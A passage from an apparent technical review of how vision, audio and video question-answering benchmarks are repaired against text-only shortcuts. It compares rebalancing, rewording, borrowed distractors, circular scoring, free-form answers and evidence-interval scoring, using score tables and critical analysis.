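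Public questions also end up in training data. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend private benchmarks or ones that change regularly, and the DatologyAI team plans to recompute its selection as new models appear. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable, because the questions differ. Song and colleagues partly address this problem with their tool for composing new benchmarks from their pool. For every test, the tool records the pool, the query, the selector's version and the random seed, so a later reader can check which questions a score refers to and run an older model on the same ones.

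## Benchmarks rebalanced, reworded or given a new answer format

Benchmark builders can also repair a test without shrinking it, by adding items that balance the answers, rewording the questions, or changing how a model has to answer.

### Paired images and reversed frequencies

The best-known early rebalanced benchmark is VQA v2, which Goyal and colleagues released in 2017. It pairs a question with two similar photographs for which the correct answers differ, such as one of yellow bananas and one of green bananas. A text-only model gives the same answer for both photographs, so at most one answer is right. Models trained on the original VQA dataset scored lower on the balanced one.

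Pairing reduces what a model can gain from guessing but doesn't eliminate it. If one photograph in every counting pair shows two objects, a model that always answers "2" still scores 50%. Several models together can do better, because one may answer "yellow", which is right for one photograph in a pair, and another "green", which is right for the other. This helps explain why the DatologyAI team's 27 models could together solve so much of VQA v2 without images, even though a single text-only model can't score above 50% on complete pairs.

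VQA-CP (for "changing priors") followed in 2018 and redistributes the VQA questions so that answers common in training are rare in the test. If 80% of the "Is there a" questions have the answer "yes" in training and only 20% do in the test, a model that has learned to answer "yes" regardless of the image scores 20% on those test questions. Models of the time did far worse on VQA-CP than on the original split, and it became a standard test for methods meant to make models use the image.

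Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, objected that many of these methods exploited the known reversal. In the example above, a model that answers "no" whenever "yes" was more common in training scores 80%, also without looking at the image. They added that researchers often used the test questions to choose between versions of a model. A high VQA-CP score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the image. The first objection matters for the subtraction method of Niu and colleagues because that method moves a model towards answers that were rare in training, and such answers are correct more often on VQA-CP than on an ordinary test.

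### Rebalancing MUSIC-AVQA

Liu and colleagues built MUSIC-AVQA v2.0 by adding 1,204 videos and about 8,100 questions, mostly with answers that had been too rare. For the heavily skewed template "Is this sound from the instrument in the video?", they replaced the soundtracks of 794 videos with those of a different instrument. In half of these, the new instrument came from the same family, which makes the mismatch harder to hear. They collected 591 videos of ensembles for the counting questions. For questions about which instrument plays first, they also mirrored videos, so that "left" became "right".

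Most of the skewed templates are now much closer to balance. The share of "indoor" answers to "Where is the performance?" fell from 72.6% to 54.7%. But the answer is still "yes" for 61.5% of the questions about whether two named instruments can be heard, just over the researchers' own 60% limit. The additions may also have created new clues. Many of the high counts now come from newly collected videos, and a model could learn to associate the look of those videos with large numbers.

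To measure the effect on scores, Liu and colleagues trained two systems, AVST and LAVISH, on 31,513 questions with the original skew and again on the same number of balanced questions. AVST is the baseline published with MUSIC-AVQA, and LAVISH is a later system.

| System | Training answers | Skewed test | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVST | skewed | 73.07 | 69.40 |
| | balanced | 72.01 | 71.15 |
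| LAVISH | skewed | 74.59 | 70.39 |
| | balanced | 74.00 | 73.35 |

When trained on skewed answers, the systems score about four points lower on the balanced test than on the skewed one. When they are trained on balanced answers, the difference is less than a point. The overall effect is modest because many templates were never badly skewed. On the audio-visual existence questions, which include the template with 90% "yes" answers, AVST trained on skewed answers scores 85.7% on the skewed test and 70.2% on the balanced one.

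Liu and colleagues also brought back paired questions, with stricter scoring. They found 1,643 pairs of yes/no questions with the same wording, different videos and opposite answers, and gave credit only when a system got both right. A system that ignores the video and sound scores zero. AVST scored 52.4%, and the best of their own systems scored 58.9%. A system that is right 72% of the time would get both answers right on about 52% of pairs if its errors were independent, so scores this low are not evidence that the systems ignore the videos.

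### Rewording the test but not the training questions

For MUSIC-AVQA-R, Ma and colleagues left the skewed training data unchanged and instead used a paraphrasing tool to reword each test question 25 times. Three annotators voted on every rewording and accepted 92.4% of them. The test set grew from 9,129 questions to 211,572, and its vocabulary became five times as large.

| System | Original wording | Reworded | Change |
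|---|---|---|---|
| STG (another name for AVST) | 71.52 | 52.80 | −18.72 |
| LAVISH | 73.76 | 57.63 | −16.13 |
| Ma and colleagues' own system | 72.20 | 66.95 | −5.25 |

Rewording a question doesn't change its answer, so the mix of answers is almost the same in both columns. The fall in the overall score must therefore come mainly from the unfamiliar wording, although Ma and colleagues present the set as a test of whether systems have learned the skew in the answers. When given only the questions, STG scores 54.1% on the original test, more than it scores on the reworded test with the video and sound, so it seems to have trouble understanding the new questions.

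Their own system probably does better because it uses VisualBERT, which had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text. Removing the system's main component for countering bias lowered its score on the reworded questions by only 2.15 points, to 64.80%, still well above LAVISH's. Adding the full method to other systems usually changed their scores by about a point or less.

MUSIC-AVQA-R also reports accuracy separately for common and rare answers, which addresses a weakness of VQA-CP, which scores models only in the reversed condition. On visual counting questions, STG scores 59.9% when the answer is common and 12.9% when it is rare. Reliance on frequent answers could explain the gap, but the rare answers are mostly large numbers, and larger groups are harder to count. On existence questions, where the rare answer is no harder, STG scores slightly higher when the answer is rare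 (77.3% against 73.4%).

### Wrong options borrowed from other questions

If the wrong options give the answer away, a benchmark's builder can replace them. Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, for questions about ten-second clips of traffic seen from above. Each question asks what a particular road user is doing, such as changing lanes or turning, and has four options. In the first version, Gemini 2.5 turned the recorded manoeuvre into a sentence and then wrote three wrong alternatives.

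The repaired version keeps the question and the correct sentence. The wrong options describe three other manoeuvres, and each is the correct answer to another question with only the label of the road user changed. Gemini originally wrote all four sentences as correct answers, so a model can't tell the right one by its style. The manoeuvres are equally common in the dataset, so none is a better guess than the others.

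The table shows the models' accuracy without the video. The first three models had no training on these questions, while the last was fine-tuned on each version before being tested on it.

| Model and items | Options written by Gemini | Borrowed options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all items | 38.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all items | 32.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, all items | 29.6 | 21.4 |
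| Fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, no "not visible" option | 91.9 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, "not visible" is a wrong option | 64.7 | 0.2 |

The headline result, a fall in blind accuracy from 66.9 to 2.9 points above chance, comes from the fourth row. The items in that row leave out the option that the road user is not visible, which makes the comparison fairer. "Not visible" is a sensible answer when the video is blank, and the fine-tuned model chooses it almost every time it is offered. The 0.2% in the last row is therefore weak evidence about text shortcuts. The same option may explain why the first three models score below 25% on the repaired version.

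Kulgod and colleagues would have badly underestimated the original problem if they had tested only untrained models, the best of which scored only 13 points above chance. They had also checked a sample of the questions by hand for giveaways such as unusually long options, but they found most of the shortcut by training a model on the questions, as Asadi and colleagues did with chest X-rays.

Borrowing also avoids the flaw of RUListening, where the option one text-only model would choose had become a poor guess. But it needs interchangeable answers. If a question asked why a man left the room, most answers borrowed from other questions would be irrelevant and easy to rule out. Kulgod and colleagues fine-tuned only one small model on one task, so it is not yet clear how well the method works for other models and tasks.

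### Circular evaluation

Builders can also keep the options and change the scoring. In circular evaluation, which came into use with MMBench, a model answers a four-option question four times, with the options shifted one place each time. It earns a point only if it picks the right option all four times. A model that always picks A scores zero, and one that guesses at random each time scores about 0.4%.

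*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* uses this method for questions that make no sense without their options, such as those beginning "Which of the following". Models that had 20 to 30% under ordinary scoring dropped to almost zero, so their earlier scores evidently came mostly from luck or a preference for certain answer positions.

Circular evaluation doesn't remove guesses based on content. A model that assumes bananas are yellow picks "yellow" wherever that option appears and is still marked correct. For example, when Gemini wrote the options for the driving questions, the fine-tuned model could answer most of them without the video, and shuffling the options lowered its score from 93.8% to 89.0%. A model with no fine-tuning fell from 29.2% to 6.5%. That is far below chance, so the shuffled score presumably requires a correct answer in more than one order.

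The stricter rule also penalises occasional slips. A model that is right 90% of the time in each run, with independent errors, is right in all four runs on only 66% of questions. Circular scores are therefore not comparable with ordinary ones, and they take four times as many runs.

### How much of the drop with free answers is lost guessing?

For other questions, the DatologyAI team removed the answer options and had a language model, Qwen3-30B, judge whether each free-form answer matched the reference answer. On AI2D's science-diagram questions, average accuracy across the 27 models fell from 77.56% to 40.53%.

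Random guessing accounts for only a small part of this 37-point drop. With four options, the correction for guessing introduced in the first section gives

q = (77.56 − 25) / (100 − 25) ≈ 70.1%

so lucky guesses contributed about 7.5 points. The other 29.6 points need a different explanation. If the models really knew only the 40.5% that they answered freely, they must have picked the right option on 62% of the remaining questions, far more than the 25% expected from luck.

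Some of that success probably comes from the options. A model may recognise an answer in a list that it couldn't recall, or it may rule out the three wrong options. Some questions may also become ambiguous without their options, and the judge may reject correct answers that are worded differently. The two overall averages don't show how much each of these causes contributes.

Hu and colleagues removed the answer options from the audio-visual benchmark EvaOmni and had two language models mark the answers, which gives an idea of how much the judge matters.

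| Model | With options | Free answers, DeepSeek as judge | Free answers, Qwen as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 58.2 | 48.9 | 43.8 |

Changing the judge moves the scores by 5 to 7 points. If the AI2D judge was too strict by a similar amount, strict marking and the loss of lucky guesses would together explain 13 to 15 of the 37 points. The rest would come from help that the options gave or from questions that can't be answered without them. This estimate is rough, because AI2D's short labels may be easier or harder to mark than answers about videos.

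A direct test would be to show the judge the four original options and ask which one each free answer is closest to. If accuracy then rose to nearly 70%, the models had known most of the answers and strict marking had hidden this. If it stayed near 40%, the models had needed to see the options.

Free-form answers don't stop a model from using general knowledge either. For example, one AI2D question is how many stages there are in a mosquito's development, and a model can answer "4" without the diagram or the options.

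### New questions about the same images

Singla and colleagues kept 540 images fixed and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each one. The first was the original question, rewritten to be harder and more dependent on the image. The second combined several smaller questions about the image. The third also drew on smaller questions, but Gemini wrote them one at a time in a conversation and was also given the original question. Gemini wrote the fourth from the image alone.

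| Model | Original | Rewritten | Smaller questions | Conversation | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3 | 46.1 | 53.3 | 58.5 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 45.7 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6 | 41.7 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 31.6 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 19.1 | 22.6 | 29.1 | 10.0 |

Singla and colleagues reason that if the image stays the same, a change in accuracy must come from the phrasing. They take the falling scores as a sign that the new questions resist text shortcuts. But the new questions differ in much more than phrasing, because they ask for different things and have different answers.

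The scores without images also count against this interpretation. For the six models tested both ways, accuracy with the image was 25 to 40 points lower on the image-only questions than on the originals. Without the image, it was only 2 to 5 points lower, because it was already below 10% on the originals. Removing text shortcuts can hardly have caused most of the drop, unless the models refused many original questions that they could have answered without the image. The image-only questions are harder, and the input gain on them is smaller.

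Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of Gemini's answer key for the image-only questions, compared with 12 to 22% for the other three sets. The reviewers agreed closely with one another, so the corrected key may be sound, but Gemini also wrote the questions, and its frequent errors in answering them may mean that they are unclear. The paper's summary that open models fall to 10–16% on the image-only set leaves out Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 42.0%, the highest of all 11 models.

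The design would be more informative if it included questions that have the same answer but differ in how much they reveal about the object. For example, "What colour is the banana?" and "What colour is the object on the left?" could both refer to the same green banana. A model that did better on the second question would probably be relying on its expectations about bananas to answer the first.

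### Asking for the evidence as well as the answer

EvaOmni has 1,027 multiple-choice questions about 392 videos. A model must choose an option and give the start and end times of the audio and visual evidence for its choice. Hu and colleagues compare these intervals with ones that experts marked and compute two scores. Both scores use a variable s, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

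coverage score = s × ½ (share of sound intervals found + share of picture intervals found)

bottleneck score = s × min(IoU of the sound, IoU of the picture)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the time that both sets of intervals cover divided by the time that at least one covers. If the expert marked 0:10 to 0:20 and the model marks 0:10 to 0:30, they share 10 of 20 seconds, so the IoU is 0.5. The coverage score counts any overlap as a hit, so a model could get a perfect score by marking the whole video. The bottleneck score prevents this, because if the expert marked ten seconds of a five-minute video, marking all of it gives an IoU of only 0.03.

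| | Accuracy | Coverage score | Bottleneck score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 96.8 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.4 | 70.8 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 58.2 | 45.7 | 14.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 20.5 |

The evidence requirement changes the order of the last two models. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash answers slightly more questions correctly, but MiMo-V2.5 is better at locating the evidence.

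A model may understand a scene and still be poor at reporting times, so a right answer with badly placed intervals isn't necessarily a guess. The number of unsupported answers also depends heavily on the cut-off. With the same threshold for sound and picture, 33% of Gemini's correct answers fail at 0.3, 48% at 0.5 and 78% at 0.7. Well-placed intervals don't prove that the model used them either, because it could guess the answer from the text and then look for a matching moment.

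The human score of 94.3% is surprisingly high. The experts recorded times in whole seconds, and an error of one second on a ten-second interval lowers the IoU to about 0.9. To average 94.3% on the worse of the two inputs, with some answers wrong, the people taking the test must have matched the reference intervals almost exactly. They could pause and replay the videos, while the models received one frame per second. The 59-point gap between people and Gemini therefore probably overstates the difference in understanding.

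### Compared with filtering

The easiest of these repairs take about as much effort as applying a filter. Once the answers have labels, a short program can borrow wrong options, and circular evaluation only requires more runs. New material takes more effort. Liu and colleagues had to find and annotate over a thousand videos, and five doctoral students wrote EvaOmni's questions, reviewed one another's work and discarded 18% of their initial submissions.

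Repairing a benchmark keeps more of the test than filtering it does. The filters for VSI-Bench and MMMU-Pro removed more than half of each test, while MUSIC-AVQA v2.0 is larger than the original. But adding questions doesn't always add information. The 211,572 questions in MUSIC-AVQA-R are rewordings of 9,129 questions, so they measure how sensitive a system is to wording but add no new videos or answers.

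Balancing the answers should also stay effective longer than filtering the questions, because it doesn't depend on which models the builder used. If half the answers to a yes/no template are "yes", no future model can beat chance on it by always saying "yes". But models can still exploit patterns the builder didn't count, or answer from general knowledge. Kulgod and colleagues checked their repair most convincingly, by training a model on the repaired questions and then withholding the video. The same test would show whether the additions to MUSIC-AVQA v2.0 introduced new patterns.

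Filtering a balanced test can unbalance it again. Suppose a VQA v2 pair asks what color the bananas are, and they are yellow in one photograph and green in the other. A text-only model answers "yellow" both times, so a filter that removes the questions it gets right deletes the yellow bananas and keeps the green ones. After enough deletions, a model can raise its score by avoiding the usual answer. A benchmark builder who uses both methods should therefore keep or delete each pair as a whole.
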